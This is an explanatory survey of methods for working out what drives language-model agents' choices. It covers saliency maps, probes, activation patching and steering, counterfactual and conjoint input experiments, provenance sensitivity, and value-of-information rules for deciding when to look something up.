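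None of the networks in the 2019 dispute was a transformer with many layers of attention, so the experiments do not measure how misleading an attention map of a current language-model agent would be. They still give good reason to test such a map before treating it as evidence of what drove a choice, since transformers mix information at least as thoroughly as those networks.

### Saliency maps for game agents

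A gradient saliency map scores each input $x_i$ by how fast the probability of the chosen action changes with it:

$$S_i = \left|\frac{\partial \pi(a \mid h)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Unlike an attention weight, the gradient of the choice probability with respect to an input $x_i$ reflects the whole network, but only for tiny changes in that input. Suppose an agent chooses between two kettles with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the difference between their scores and $x_i$ is a kettle's rating. The gradient is $p(1-p)$ times the effect of $x_i$ on $z$. That factor is 0.25 when the agent is undecided and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99, so a rating with the same effect on the scores looks about 25 times less important in the confident choice.

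Perturbation maps use larger changes. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred one small patch of the game screen at a time and measured how far the agent's output moved:

$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert f(I) - f(I_{ij}) \right\rVert^2$$

Here $I$ is the original screen, $I_{ij}$ is the screen with a blur around position $(i,j)$, and $f$ gives the network's scores for the actions. Greydanus and colleagues made similar maps for the estimate of future reward. In Breakout, where the player breaks through a wall of bricks with a ball, the maps highlighted where a tunnel through the wall was forming. They took this as a sign that the agent had learned a tunnelling strategy. They also trained an agent on screens with added pixels that indicated an expert's move, and the maps showed that it relied on those pixels.

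Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers had used saliency maps and found that many of the resulting explanations were subjective or impossible to falsify. They then tested some of these explanations in versions of Atari games they could edit. If a Breakout agent responds to tunnels themselves, the saliency should move with the tunnel, but it did not do so consistently. When they changed the displayed score in the maze game Amidar, the changes in saliency did not reliably match the changes in the agent's play. They recommended using saliency maps to generate hypotheses rather than to confirm them.

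The two papers are compatible. Blurring a patch changes the input, so a bright spot on the map is evidence that the pixels there affect the output. It does not establish that the agent responds to the object a viewer recognises there, or that it would respond to the same object elsewhere. A blurred patch may also look like nothing in the training data, so the network may react to it differently than it would to a missing ball.

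### What a probe can establish

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal states. To test for information about which kettle is better rated, a researcher collects states $h$ from many shopping pages, labels each with the right answer, and fits

$$P(\text{A is better rated} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta \cdot h + b)}}$$

If the probe succeeds on new pages, a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$ is enough to recover the answer, but the rest of the network may never compute that sum. Suppose $h$ consists of two numbers. The first tracks the ratings, the second tracks which kettle is in the first tab, and the later layers use only the second. A probe could recover the ratings perfectly even though they have no effect on the purchase.

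More generally, let the agent's preference for A be $u \cdot h$, where $h$ is its internal state. Adding a small amount $\delta$ of the probe's direction $\theta$ to $h$ changes the preference by $\delta\, u \cdot \theta$. If $u$ and $\theta$ are at right angles, this changes the probe's reading but not the preference.

Training on text rewards a language model for representing many things that do not bear on the current choice, so we should expect it to contain information it doesn't use. A probe can also compute something that the network does not. With enough labelled examples, for instance, it may learn to combine prices and ratings into an estimate of quality.

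### Represented but not used

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked whether a probe can identify the better action from a language-model agent's internal state even when the agent picks a worse one. They studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B in two environments.

The first, Grid, is a 5-by-5 maze with hidden obstacles. The agent has 24 steps to reach the goal. At each step it observes the four neighbouring cells, and the prompt records every cell seen so far. The smaller Qwen model succeeded on 12.64% of the 1,400 mazes and went back and forth between actions in 81.2% of its attempts. Yet a probe recovered the contents of all 25 map cells without error from about 80% of the model's internal states, so a failure to represent the map does not explain most of the poor play.

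Luo and colleagues then defined the value of a move as minus the length of the shortest path to the goal after that move, treating unseen cells as free. They trained a linear probe to predict the values of all four moves from the agent's internal state at the last token of the prompt, before the agent wrote anything. The probe also worked where obstacles forced a detour, so it did more than measure the straight-line distance to the goal.

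The simulated shop WebShop has no map from which to calculate value, so Luo and colleagues estimated it from repeated runs. They took pages where the agent could click on several products, let it continue from each click in 40 separate runs, and averaged the final rewards. Their probe compared the internal representations of two products and predicted which had the higher average. It covered only product clicks, because searches have too many possible wordings to list in advance.

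Luo and colleagues checked whether the agent's choice and the probe's choice were right at the same decision points. In Grid, only the probe was right in 34.2% to 58.3% of cases, and only the agent was right in at most 1.8%. In WebShop, only the probe was right in 39.8% to 43.9% of cases, and only the agent was right in 8.3% to 12.7%. They call this gap "value-policy dissociation".

The next step was to change the internal states. Luo and colleagues first pushed them in the direction that the probe uses to read value, which had small and inconsistent effects on the agent's preferences. They then developed a method called Natural Value Transport, which learns how internal states differ when values differ. For Grid, they compared prompts that were identical except that one cell was free or blocked. For WebShop, they compared products on the same page. From these pairs, they fitted a matrix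 $B$ that converts a difference in value $\Delta v$ into a difference in internal state $\Delta h$:

$$B = \arg\min_B \sum_i w_i \left\lVert \Delta h_i - B\,\Delta v_i \right\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert B \rVert^2$$

The weights $w_i$ balance the comparisons, and the last term penalises large entries in $B$. Adding $B\,\Delta v$ to the state shifted preferences towards the action the probe favoured, most consistently in later layers. Neither random edits of the same size nor edits that scrambled what the method had learned reproduced this pattern consistently.

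Finally, they combined the two parts. During a task, the probe picked an action and the learned edit pushed the agent towards it.

| Environment and model | Agent wrong, probe right | Result without the edit | Result with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% | 14% solved | 30% solved |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 58% solved | 64% solved |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% | 59% solved | 68% solved |
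| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.9% | 0.473 reward | 0.501 reward |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 39.8% | 0.417 reward | 0.458 reward |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 39.8% | 0.358 reward | 0.452 reward |

The Grid results come from 100 mazes per model, so GPT-OSS-20B's gain is six mazes. The Grid procedure also replaced moves into known obstacles or off the grid with the probe's best valid move, which may account for part of the improvement. The WebShop results cover 454 to 671 episodes per model, each with at least one choice among several products.

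These experiments are good evidence that the states contain information that could improve the agents' choices. It is less certain that the agents themselves compute the value of each action. In WebShop, the agents picked the better product in only about half of the comparisons, roughly what guessing would achieve. The probe was trained on examples labelled with the eventual reward, so it may have calculated a value by combining information that the network keeps separate. Marking a cell as blocked also changes whatever the network represents about obstacles, and that change, rather than a change in value, may be what redirects the agent. The study does not explain how the value information arises or why the agents fail to act on it, and it covers only three fairly small models.

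An edit can also improve overall results while introducing new errors. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, edited the internal states of seven language models that had to choose between answering, calling a tool, asking for clarification and declining. On Phi-3.5-mini, their edit produced a net gain of 55 correct decisions, compared with 14 for random edits, but it made 52 of the 93 originally correct decisions it was applied to wrong. With four possible actions, an edit can also replace one mistake with another. They also found that the layers where a probe detects an error well are not always those where an edit can correct it.

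### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation removes the contribution of one component, such as an attention head, by setting its output to zero or to an average. If the choice changes, the component mattered in that situation, but if the choice stays the same, another component may have supplied the same information. Removal can also put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, which is why Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining attention weights after each deletion.

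Activation patching uses states that the network itself produced. The experimenter runs the network on an original prompt and on an altered one, then repeats the altered run with one part of the state copied from the original. The effect on action $a$ is

$$\Delta P = P\big(a \mid \tilde{x},\, h_k \leftarrow h_k(x)\big) - P(a \mid \tilde{x})$$

where $x$ is the original prompt, $\tilde{x}$ the altered one, and $h_k$ the copied part. In the kettle example, lowering the rating of kettle A from 4.6 to 4.1 reduced the probability of buying it from 0.80 to 0.35. Suppose that copying the state at the product name in layer 10 raises the probability back to 0.71. That part of the state then restores 0.36 of the lost 0.45, or 80%, so it can carry most of the rating's effect on this choice.

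The result depends on how the two prompts differ. If the altered prompt had a different brand as well as a different rating, the copied state might carry information about either one. Copying can also miss parts of the model that affect the choice only in combination.

### Why a head attends where it does

Patching can show that an attention head matters without explaining why it gave a word a large weight. The circuit-tracing method that Anthropic researchers published in early 2025 has the same limitation, because it follows how information moves through a language model but treats the attention weights as given. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

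They describe internal states in terms of features, which are directions that correspond to recognisable concepts. A separate network learns these features by approximating each state as a sum of a few of them. If the state at the current token is approximately $\sum_i a_i f_i$ and the state at an earlier token is approximately $\sum_j b_j g_j$, the attention score between them splits into one term for each pair of features:

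$$s \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j \,(W_Q f_i)\cdot(W_K g_j)$$

The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ produce an attention head's queries and keys. A large term in the attention score means a feature at the current token and a feature at an earlier token together raised the score. In a shopping agent, for example, a feature for "about to compare costs" might interact with a feature for "this is a price". In a multiple-choice question, Kamath and colleagues found heads that attended to the correct option because features marking it as correct interacted with features for needing to give an answer.

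This decomposition explains an attention score more precisely than a map can, but the explanation is incomplete. The features only approximate the state, so part of the score may have no interpretation. A token's attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens, because the softmax normalizes them together. The decomposition also does not show how the attended information affects the final choice. Finding that out requires following the values through later layers and testing the result with interventions.

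### Web agents that name elements which do not exist

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) applied most of these tools to a single practical failure. The agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, navigated live websites and received a list of available actions at each step, but it sometimes chose an action that was not on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the car dealer CarMax's website, it tried to type into a search field that was not on the list, although it could have clicked "Shop". Of 2,071 actions, 32.6% were hallucinations of this kind.

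A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted these errors before the agent had written anything. Its AUC was 0.80, meaning it scored a randomly chosen hallucination above a randomly chosen valid action 80% of the time. Aghzal and colleagues also translated intermediate states into words. In the later layers, hallucinating runs settled on general labels such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore", as if the agent were following a plan for websites in general rather than the page in front of it.

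Pushing the agent's internal state towards the valid side of a probe corrected 85% of hallucinations but turned 7% of valid actions into hallucinations. If those rates held for every action in the data, hallucinations would fall from 32.6% to about 9.5%, and the edit would have introduced roughly half of those that remained. The probe came from the point where the agent begins to name the page element. When the researchers presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of as JSON, the correction rate fell to 58%, so the probe's direction seems to depend partly on the list's format.

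Edits to individual components were much less successful. The best combination strengthened all the attention heads in one layer and weakened the feed-forward parts of three layers, which process each token's vector separately. It corrected 8.9% of hallucinations and spoiled 2.4% of valid actions. Another combination corrected 5.9% and spoiled 27.6%. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the failure is spread over many components, whereas common methods for finding circuits, including circuit tracing, rely on the assumption that a few components cause most of a behavior.

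They used patching to find out which part of the prompt mattered when the agent wrote "Search". Adding noise to the task description left the probability of that word at 0.67, while adding noise to the action list lowered it to 0.33. Restoring the original state in layer 27 recovered 0.36. This is weak evidence about where the decision arises, because layer 27 is the last of the model's 28 layers, and restoring the final state at the point where the model produces the word almost guarantees the original output. Restoring only the attention or feed-forward output of a single layer recovered less than 0.08.

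The action list influences the error, but the study did not identify which of the list's properties leads the agent to invent an element. The list's role also varied between steps. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same element before and could recover its name from the history after the researchers corrupted the list.

Patching between a valid and a hallucinated choice was even harder, because the two usually came from different pages and tasks. Aghzal and colleagues tried to create matched pairs by removing the agent's chosen action from the list, but this produced a hallucination in only 38% of cases. By the next step, the original and altered runs chose the same action only 28% of the time, so their internal states were no longer comparable. The researchers also had no independent record of which input the agent had relied on, so they couldn't check an explanation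 against a known answer.

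## How can experiments on the inputs reveal what drove a choice?

Experiments on the inputs only require a researcher to control what the agent receives and record what it chooses, so they also work on commercial models whose internal states outsiders cannot inspect. They directly test which inputs drive a choice, but they reveal much less about how the network gets from the input to the choice.

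### Changing one part of the input

A counterfactual edit changes one part of the input and keeps the rest fixed, such as lowering the rating of kettle A. To test a whole attribute, researchers usually either remove it, so that neither kettle's page has a rating, or equalise it, so that both kettles have the same rating. They also call these tests occlusion.

Freedman and Toni had GPT-5-mini choose between two drugs, each with low, medium or high efficacy, safety, adherence and durability. They either dropped an attribute or equalised it by setting it to medium for both drugs. The attributes that had mattered most in the model's earlier choices also changed its choice most often when dropped or equalised. Equalising safety shows the model that the drugs tie on it, whereas dropping safety removes that information, so the model may make an assumption about it.

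When the input consists of several passages of text, researchers often remove one at a time. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the usual score for passage $c_i$:

$$s_i = \log P(y \mid C, x) - \log P(y \mid C \setminus c_i, x)$$

Here $y$ is the model's response, $x$ is the question and $C$ is the full set of passages. If removing a review halves the probability of the response, the review's score is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. A score near zero may mean that the model learned the fact in training and did not need the passage.

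Researchers can also edit a step in an agent's run. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step of a failed attempt, such as a tool call, and has the agent redo everything after it. If the new attempt succeeds, the original step is a candidate cause of the failure. Because the agent redoes the later steps, the result includes the edited step's indirect effects.

### Randomising many attributes at once

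Single edits explain one choice at a time. To learn how an agent responds to an attribute in general, researchers use conjoint experiments, a method from the study of human preferences. In the typical design, described in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), people choose between profiles, such as political candidates, with randomly drawn attributes. Four attributes with three levels each give 81 profiles and 3,240 possible pairs. *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026), which simulates customers with language models, therefore uses an orthogonal design, a smaller set of comparisons in which the attributes still vary independently.

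A choice model then estimates the attribute weights. Freedman and Toni code low, medium and high as −1, 0 and 1, and write $d_f$ for option A's level on attribute $f$ minus option B's. If $p$ is the probability of choosing A, their logistic model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f d_f$$

The left side is the log-odds of choosing A, and $\beta_f$ is the weight of attribute $f$. The constant $\beta_0$ measures any preference for A when the two options tie on every attribute, such as a preference caused by A coming first. Fitting the model means finding the $\beta$ values that make the observed choices most probable.

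Suppose the weights are 1.2 for safety and 0.8 for efficacy, and the constant is zero. Drug A is one level better than drug B on safety and two levels worse on efficacy, and they tie on the rest. Safety contributes 1.2 × 1 = 1.2 and efficacy contributes 0.8 × (−2) = −1.6, so the log-odds are −0.4 and

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{0.4}} \approx 0.40$$

The model predicts that the agent will choose drug B because of efficacy, even though safety has the larger weight. The probability of choosing A would rise to 0.77 if the drugs were equally effective and fall to 0.17 if they were equally safe, so safety favours A, the drug the agent is less likely to choose. An attribute's weight describes how the agent responds to it over many choices, while its contribution to this choice also depends on how much the two drugs differ on it.

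Freedman and Toni fitted such models to choices between drugs, public policies and software, and used them to check the reasons language models give for their choices. The fitted models predicted 80.4% of choices on new pairs, and a rule that weighted all attributes equally was 11% less accurate. When the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the fitted model identified the irrelevant attribute as the leading driver in less than 2% of cases. But about one prediction in five was wrong, so what the model infers about any single choice is uncertain. The inference is least reliable when the two largest contributions are almost equal, because a small error in a weight is then enough to change which is larger.

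### Correlated attributes and interactions

If the more expensive kettle always has the better rating, an agent that follows ratings and an agent that prefers high prices will make identical purchases, and no statistical model can tell them apart from such data. Varying the attributes independently solves this problem. Freedman and Toni did this only approximately, because they kept only pairs in which each option was better on at least one attribute. An advantage on one attribute was therefore somewhat more likely to come with a disadvantage on another. A regression can still separate the effects of partly correlated attributes, but it needs more data.

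The logistic model also assumes that contributions simply add up. An agent might care about a drug's safety only if the drug works, in which case a single weight for safety would be too low for effective drugs and too high for ineffective ones. Researchers can add a term for the combination of safety and efficacy, then check whether it improves predictions on new pairs. With few inputs, they can instead run the agent on every combination. If $v$ is the agent's score for an option when only the listed inputs are present, the interaction between inputs $a$ and $b$ is

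$$I(a,b) = v(a,b) - v(a) - v(b) + v(\varnothing)$$

The interaction between two inputs is zero when their combined effect equals the sum of their separate effects. If the score rises from 0 to 1 only when both inputs are present, the interaction is 1. If either input alone is enough to raise the score to 1, the interaction is −1. Each added input doubles the number of combinations, so testing every combination of eight inputs requires 256 runs.

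### Order and chance

An agent may favour an option because of its position. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer to multiple-choice questions through all four positions. With five example questions in the prompt, the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-1.7B varied by 56.9 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the large model GPT-5.2. But when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. These questions have right answers, so position could matter more in a choice between two options of similar quality.

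In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), most models given 160 options chose mainly from the early part of the list, and a similar preference remained when the researchers reversed the numbering. The direction of the bias can also depend on the form of answer the researcher asks for. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), GPT-5-mini leaned towards the first-listed answer by 15.8 points when it restated its verdict in its own words, and towards the last-listed one by 23.3 points when it had to answer yes or no.

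Researchers can correct for this by presenting every pair in both orders, as Freedman and Toni did. Suppose that in the drug example the constant is 0.5 in favour of whichever drug comes first. The probability of choosing drug A is then 0.52 when it comes first and 0.29 when it comes second. The average, 0.41, is close to the 0.40 that the attributes alone would produce. But the average does not show that the order determined which drug the agent was more likely to choose, so researchers should also report order as a driver of the choice.

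Chance can produce apparent effects too, because language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability. If an agent buys kettle A with probability 0.6, two runs on identical pages will disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. A researcher who ran the agent once before and once after an irrelevant edit would see the choice change almost half the time. Answers often vary much less than this. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, 82.7% of the combinations of question and model produced the same answer in all 33 runs.

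Researchers usually deal with this randomness by running both versions of the prompt many times and comparing the rates. With 100 runs of each and probabilities near 0.5, the difference still has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) describes an alternative for researchers who control how the model samples. They save the random draws from the original run and reuse them with the edited prompt, so that the two runs don't differ because of new random draws.

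### Unnatural edits

An edit can change an agent's behavior just because the result looks strange. An agent may leave a product page without a price because the page looks broken, not because price matters to its choice. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes a similar problem with deleting the question from a prompt. The deletion disrupts the answer regardless of the evidence, so a removal test may attribute most of the answer to the question.

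Researchers can reduce the problem by substituting realistic values, such as a different price. They can also measure how much editing itself disturbs the results by making an irrelevant edit of the same size. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, used grey boxes to cover the evidence for an answer in long documents. As a control, they covered random lines of the same total area. The random boxes changed between 3.7% and 10.1% of results, depending on the model, so only a larger effect is good evidence that the covered text mattered.

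### When either of two cues is enough

Some choices are overdetermined. An agent might buy a kettle that is both cheaper and better rated when either advantage alone would be enough. A researcher who removes one advantage at a time will see the same choice and wrongly conclude that neither matters.

Yuan and colleagues measured how often this happens when a document repeats a fact. One of their questions asks what share of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The answer, 92%, appears in both a chart and the text on page 7, and again in both on page 34. The researchers gave four models six pages that always included a second copy of the relevant fact. When they covered only the location marked as the evidence in the test, 76% to 94% of the correct answers stayed correct. When they covered every copy they had identified, only 20% to 53% did. For 41% to 56% of the correct answers,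 covering only the marked location failed to show that the model depended on the fact. Each figure comes from only 25 to 32 questions, which the researchers selected because the documents contained copies.

The obvious remedy is to cover all the copies at once, which requires finding them. An automatic detector closed 78% of the gap between covering one copy and covering all of them in each of the three models for which the researchers made this comparison. Even finding every copy would not reveal which one the model had read.

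Another remedy is to present each cue alone. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) applies this to models that receive two inputs. If each input alone leads to the same answer as the pair, either was sufficient, and if neither does, the model needed both.

Shapley values, from game theory, divide the credit instead. They average a cue's effect over all the orders in which the cues could be added. If either of two cues is enough to raise the probability of a purchase from 0 to 1, the one added first gets all the credit, so each averages 0.5. Removing them one at a time would give both a score of zero. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure in teams of agents where every member has an identical clone. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) lists a method that applies Shapley values to the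 events in an agent's run. A cue with a value of 0.5 could be redundant or just have a moderate effect, so researchers still need to test the cues alone and together.

### Changing only the source of a statement

An agent that reads emails, old notes and database records should not give them all the same authority. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents respond to the source of a statement. In each of 450 tasks, the agent had to choose its next action, and the researchers checked which tool it chose and two of the arguments it passed to that tool.

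The researchers added a sentence to the prompt and labelled its source as either a trusted current record or an untrusted external note. Only the label changed. The prompt also contained a policy about which sources the agent could rely on. In one task, the correct action was to exchange an item. The supporting sentence stated that the customer wanted an exchange, and the competing sentence called for cancelling the order.

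Across five models, changing the label changed the tool or argument in 5.4% of comparisons with a competing sentence and in 1.7% of comparisons with a supporting sentence.

| Model | Changed action, supporting sentence | Changed action, competing sentence | Errors with no added sentence | Errors with untrusted competing sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.6% | 0.8% | 3.6% | 3.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.1% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 2.7% |
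| Qwen3-30B | 0.3% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.0% | 8.3% | 6.1% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6.3% | 15.0% | 20.5% | 28.1% |
| All five | 1.7% | 5.4% | 6.7% | 9.5% |

A changed action can be an improvement. When the label on a competing sentence went from trusted to untrusted, 4.0% of the results went from wrong to right and 1.2% from right to wrong, roughly as we would expect from agents that partly discount untrusted sources. A low rate of change can also be a bad sign, because an agent that obeyed the competing sentence under both labels would have a rate of zero. Error rates better measure the influence of untrusted text. An untrusted competing sentence raised the error rate from 6.7% to 9.5%, and the rate was 14.9% without the policy in the prompt. The policy helped Mistral most, lowering its error rate from 20.8% to 2.7%, but did not help DeepSeek.

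Liao and colleagues also looked for inputs whose influence might show only after the correct evidence was removed. In one task, the user authorises two bags while an outdated preference lists four. Qwen3-4B correctly chose two. When the researchers removed the user's authorisation, it chose four, and when they also removed the outdated preference, it chose two again.

The same sequence of right, wrong and right again occurred in 2.4% of 12,120 comparisons across four models. The researchers removed all the unauthorised competing items at once, so the sequence does not show which item caused the error. The result also depends on which items the researchers judged unauthorised, and in a sample, the consensus of three outside annotators matched only 78.9% of the researchers' labels.

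These rates come from tasks designed to contain conflicting evidence, so they are not estimates of how often deployed agents make such errors. The source labels were also only words in the prompt, whereas a deployed agent may receive trusted and untrusted information through different tools.

### Checking an explanation by rerunning the agent

The same kind of edit can test an explanation. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) built FAX, a system in which a language model explains the choices of a separate agent that plays Crafter, a survival game about gathering resources and making tools. The language model first drafts an explanation using several analysis tools, some of which only approximate what drives the agent. It then splits the draft into claims and tests the doubtful ones by editing the game state and rerunning the agent's policy.

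Suppose the draft includes the claim that the agent made a stone pickaxe to get iron. FAX can remove the iron from the state and check whether the agent still makes the pickaxe. If the agent does, FAX removes or rewrites the claim. If the action changes as the claim predicts, the claim can stay. If the edit is invalid or creates an impossible state, FAX marks the test as inconclusive, and the final explanation either omits the claim or presents it as uncertain.

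Kim and colleagues scored explanations using 41 questions about three policies, which they had trained to seek diamonds, hoard items or avoid attacking monsters. For each explanation, a language model wrote five predictions of what the agent would do after particular edits, and the researchers ran the policy to check them. FAX's explanations led to correct predictions 46% of the time, compared with 20% for the best other method, a dashboard of raw results from the analysis tools, and 17% for FAX without its testing step. Every method that used a language model to write the explanation scored at least 0.96 out of 1 for fluency, so fluency scores did not indicate which explanations were accurate.

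Rewriting alone did not produce the improvement, since the score was 18% when the language model reflected on its draft and revised it. Part of FAX's advantage may still come from the extra information it gets by rerunning the policy, because the researchers did not give the other methods the same number of extra runs. An explanation that reports a few tested behaviours may also lead to easier predictions than one that describes a broad strategy.

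Kim and colleagues also tested FAX on three standard datasets by having it explain classifiers that predict, for example, whether a patient has diabetes. It scored 0.70, slightly below the 0.74 of a language model with no access to the classifier. Random explanations score about 0.5. General knowledge about diabetes was apparently enough to predict much of what the classifier would do. The researchers then retrained each classifier without its most important feature. FAX scored 0.71 on the new classifiers, while the language model without access fell to either 0.60 or 0.68 (the paper gives both figures).

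FAX can reject true explanations when a choice is overdetermined. Suppose the agent retreats because its health is low and a zombie is close, and either would be enough. Removing the zombie would leave the action unchanged, so FAX would wrongly reject the claim that the zombie mattered. It would reject the claim about health for the same reason. Changing both at once would reveal the dependence, but under Kim and colleagues' rules, edits that change several meaningful factors count as inconclusive.

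## How does an agent decide whether to look something up?

An agent with both kettle pages open can buy a kettle now or read the reviews first. The standard rule in decision theory is to look if the expected improvement in the decision is worth more than the time and resources spent looking. Language-model agents usually get their search habits from examples, rewards and prompts instead of this rule. These habits can lead an agent to search when it could have answered correctly without help, or to guess when it needed help.

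### The value of information

Suppose kettle A is worth 5 to the user. Kettle B is worth 8 if its lid seals and 0 if it leaks, and the agent considers both equally likely. Without more information, the agent should buy A, since B is worth only 4 on average. If it could find out about the lid first, it would buy B if the lid seals and A if it leaks, which is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5 on average. Looking up the lid is therefore worth up to 6.5 − 5 = 1.5.

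In general, let $e$ be an action that produces an observation $o$, and let $U(a)$ be the value of choosing option $a$. The value of information is

$$\mathrm{VOI}(e) = \mathbb{E}_o\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid o]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)]$$

The agent should take the action with the largest $\mathrm{VOI}(e) - c(e)$, where $c(e)$ measures the resources that looking uses, or decide at once if this difference isn't positive for any action. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) gives an equivalent rule, citing Ronald Howard's 1966 work. It includes "commit now" as an option with $c = 0$.

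Real reviews are less reliable than this example assumes. Suppose a review is right about the lid 80% of the time. After a favourable review, B is worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, so the agent buys it, and after an unfavourable one it buys A. The purchase is then worth 5.7 on average, which makes the review worth 0.7. If reviews were right only 60% of the time, B would be worth 4.8 after a favourable one, and the agent would buy A in either case. Such a review would still be evidence about the lid, but it would be worth nothing to this agent because it could not change the purchase.

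### When to stop and when to ask

The same rule applies after each new piece of information. Once the agent has read one favourable review of the 80% kind, a second, independent one is worth 0.32, because only an unfavourable review would change the decision to buy. The agent should therefore stop after one review if each costs 0.5, but read a second if each costs 0.1.

An agent that considers only the next observation can stop too early. After an unfavourable first review, a favourable second one would only restore even odds, and the agent would still buy A, so the second review is worth nothing on its own. But two favourable reviews in a row would make B the better choice. Reading a second review, and a third if the second is favourable, is worth about 0.22 before costs. At 0.1 per review, the expected cost is about 0.13, so the agent should keep reading.

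An agent can also ask the user, but answering takes the user's time. Suppose the user wants "a small kettle", which could mean one with a low capacity or one with a narrow base, and a wrong guess would waste 4 minutes of the user's time. If the agent is 90% sure of one reading, asking saves 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 minutes on average. If it is only 50% sure, asking saves 2 minutes. If answering takes 1 minute, the agent should ask only in the second case. Asking is less worthwhile when the user can easily reverse a mistake, because a wrong guess then wastes less time.

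### Acquiring, transforming and probing

In cognitive science, an epistemic action is one that improves the basis for a later choice. For example, turning a whole Rubik's Cube to see another side leaves the puzzle unchanged but makes the next move easier to judge. Liu and colleagues apply this idea to language-model agents and divide epistemic actions into three kinds. An agent can acquire evidence it lacks, transform evidence it has into a more useful form, or probe a system to produce evidence that does not yet exist. A shopping agent acquires evidence by opening the reviews and transforms it by putting prices and ratings in a table. It might probe the shop by adding a second kettle to the cart to see whether the delivery charge changes.

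The classification explains why a calculator can be useful even though it adds no new facts. The numbers in 867 × 671 already determine the answer, so an ideal reasoner would gain nothing from a calculator, but a language model may gain a lot. Liu and colleagues therefore define the value of an epistemic action relative to the agent that takes it. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model is right with probability $p$ alone and $q$ with the tool, the call is worth $q - p$. For a small model with $p = 0.55$ and $q = 0.99$, that is 0.44. For a larger model with $p = 0.98$ and the same $q$, it is 0.01, and even a small delay or expense would outweigh the benefit.

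The rule can only rank actions that the agent's designers have made available. Liu and colleagues point out that an agent with only a search tool cannot choose to run a controlled comparison, even if it accurately estimates how useful one would be.

### How agents acquire the habit

If developers train an agent only on examples that contain tool calls, it may learn how to call a tool but not when a call is unnecessary. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to teach both by fine-tuning three models on 900 tasks. If a model could solve a task without tools, the training example was a direct answer. Otherwise, it was a full attempt using tools. Accuracy rose by 2 to 3 percentage points, but only one model made fewer calls, with a drop of 18%. In a further test with 6,000 examples, full fine-tuning slightly increased the number of calls Qwen3-4B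 made. Sun and colleagues note that other training objectives might work better.

Developers can also reward the agent for correct final answers and let it discover when searching helps. A needless search does not reduce this reward if the final answer is correct. In *A Picture of Agentic Search*, Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026) gave two versions of Search-R1, an agent trained this way, the same 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, a test set whose questions require several facts. The version with 3 billion parameters made 296 searches, while the version with 7 billion made about 18,400. Similar rewards can therefore produce one agent that almost never searches and another that searches routinely.

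Neither agent had a reliable rule for when to stop searching. On open-ended questions, the smaller one usually searched little, but one of its runs continued for 186 steps. Pezzuti and colleagues cite earlier research in which dissatisfied people typically gave up after rewording a query two or three times. In long runs, the agents tended to alternate between substantially new queries and exact repeats of earlier ones. Repeating a query to an unchanged document collection should return the same documents, so it provides almost no new information.

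A penalty for each call would bring the reward closer to the decision rule. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a penalty of $\lambda$ for each of $n$ calls,

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - \lambda n$$

a single call pays off only if it raises the probability of a correct answer by more than $\lambda$. The difficulty is that this probability depends on how well the agent currently uses the results. Early in training it may use them badly, and the penalty could then teach it to stop calling tools before it has learned to benefit from them.

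### Overuse by default

Developers can also change an agent's habits through the prompt, without further training. Sun and colleagues tested this with When2Tool, a set of 18 simulated environments, 15 with a single step and three with a chain of three steps. Depending on the environment, the model has to judge whether it can do a calculation, whether it knows a fact, or whether it can trace a procedure without a mistake. The calculation and procedure tools mostly transform information already in the prompt, while the fact tools acquire new information. An easy factual task is to name the capital of France, and a hard one is to answer a question about an invented entity, which the model cannot know about from its training.

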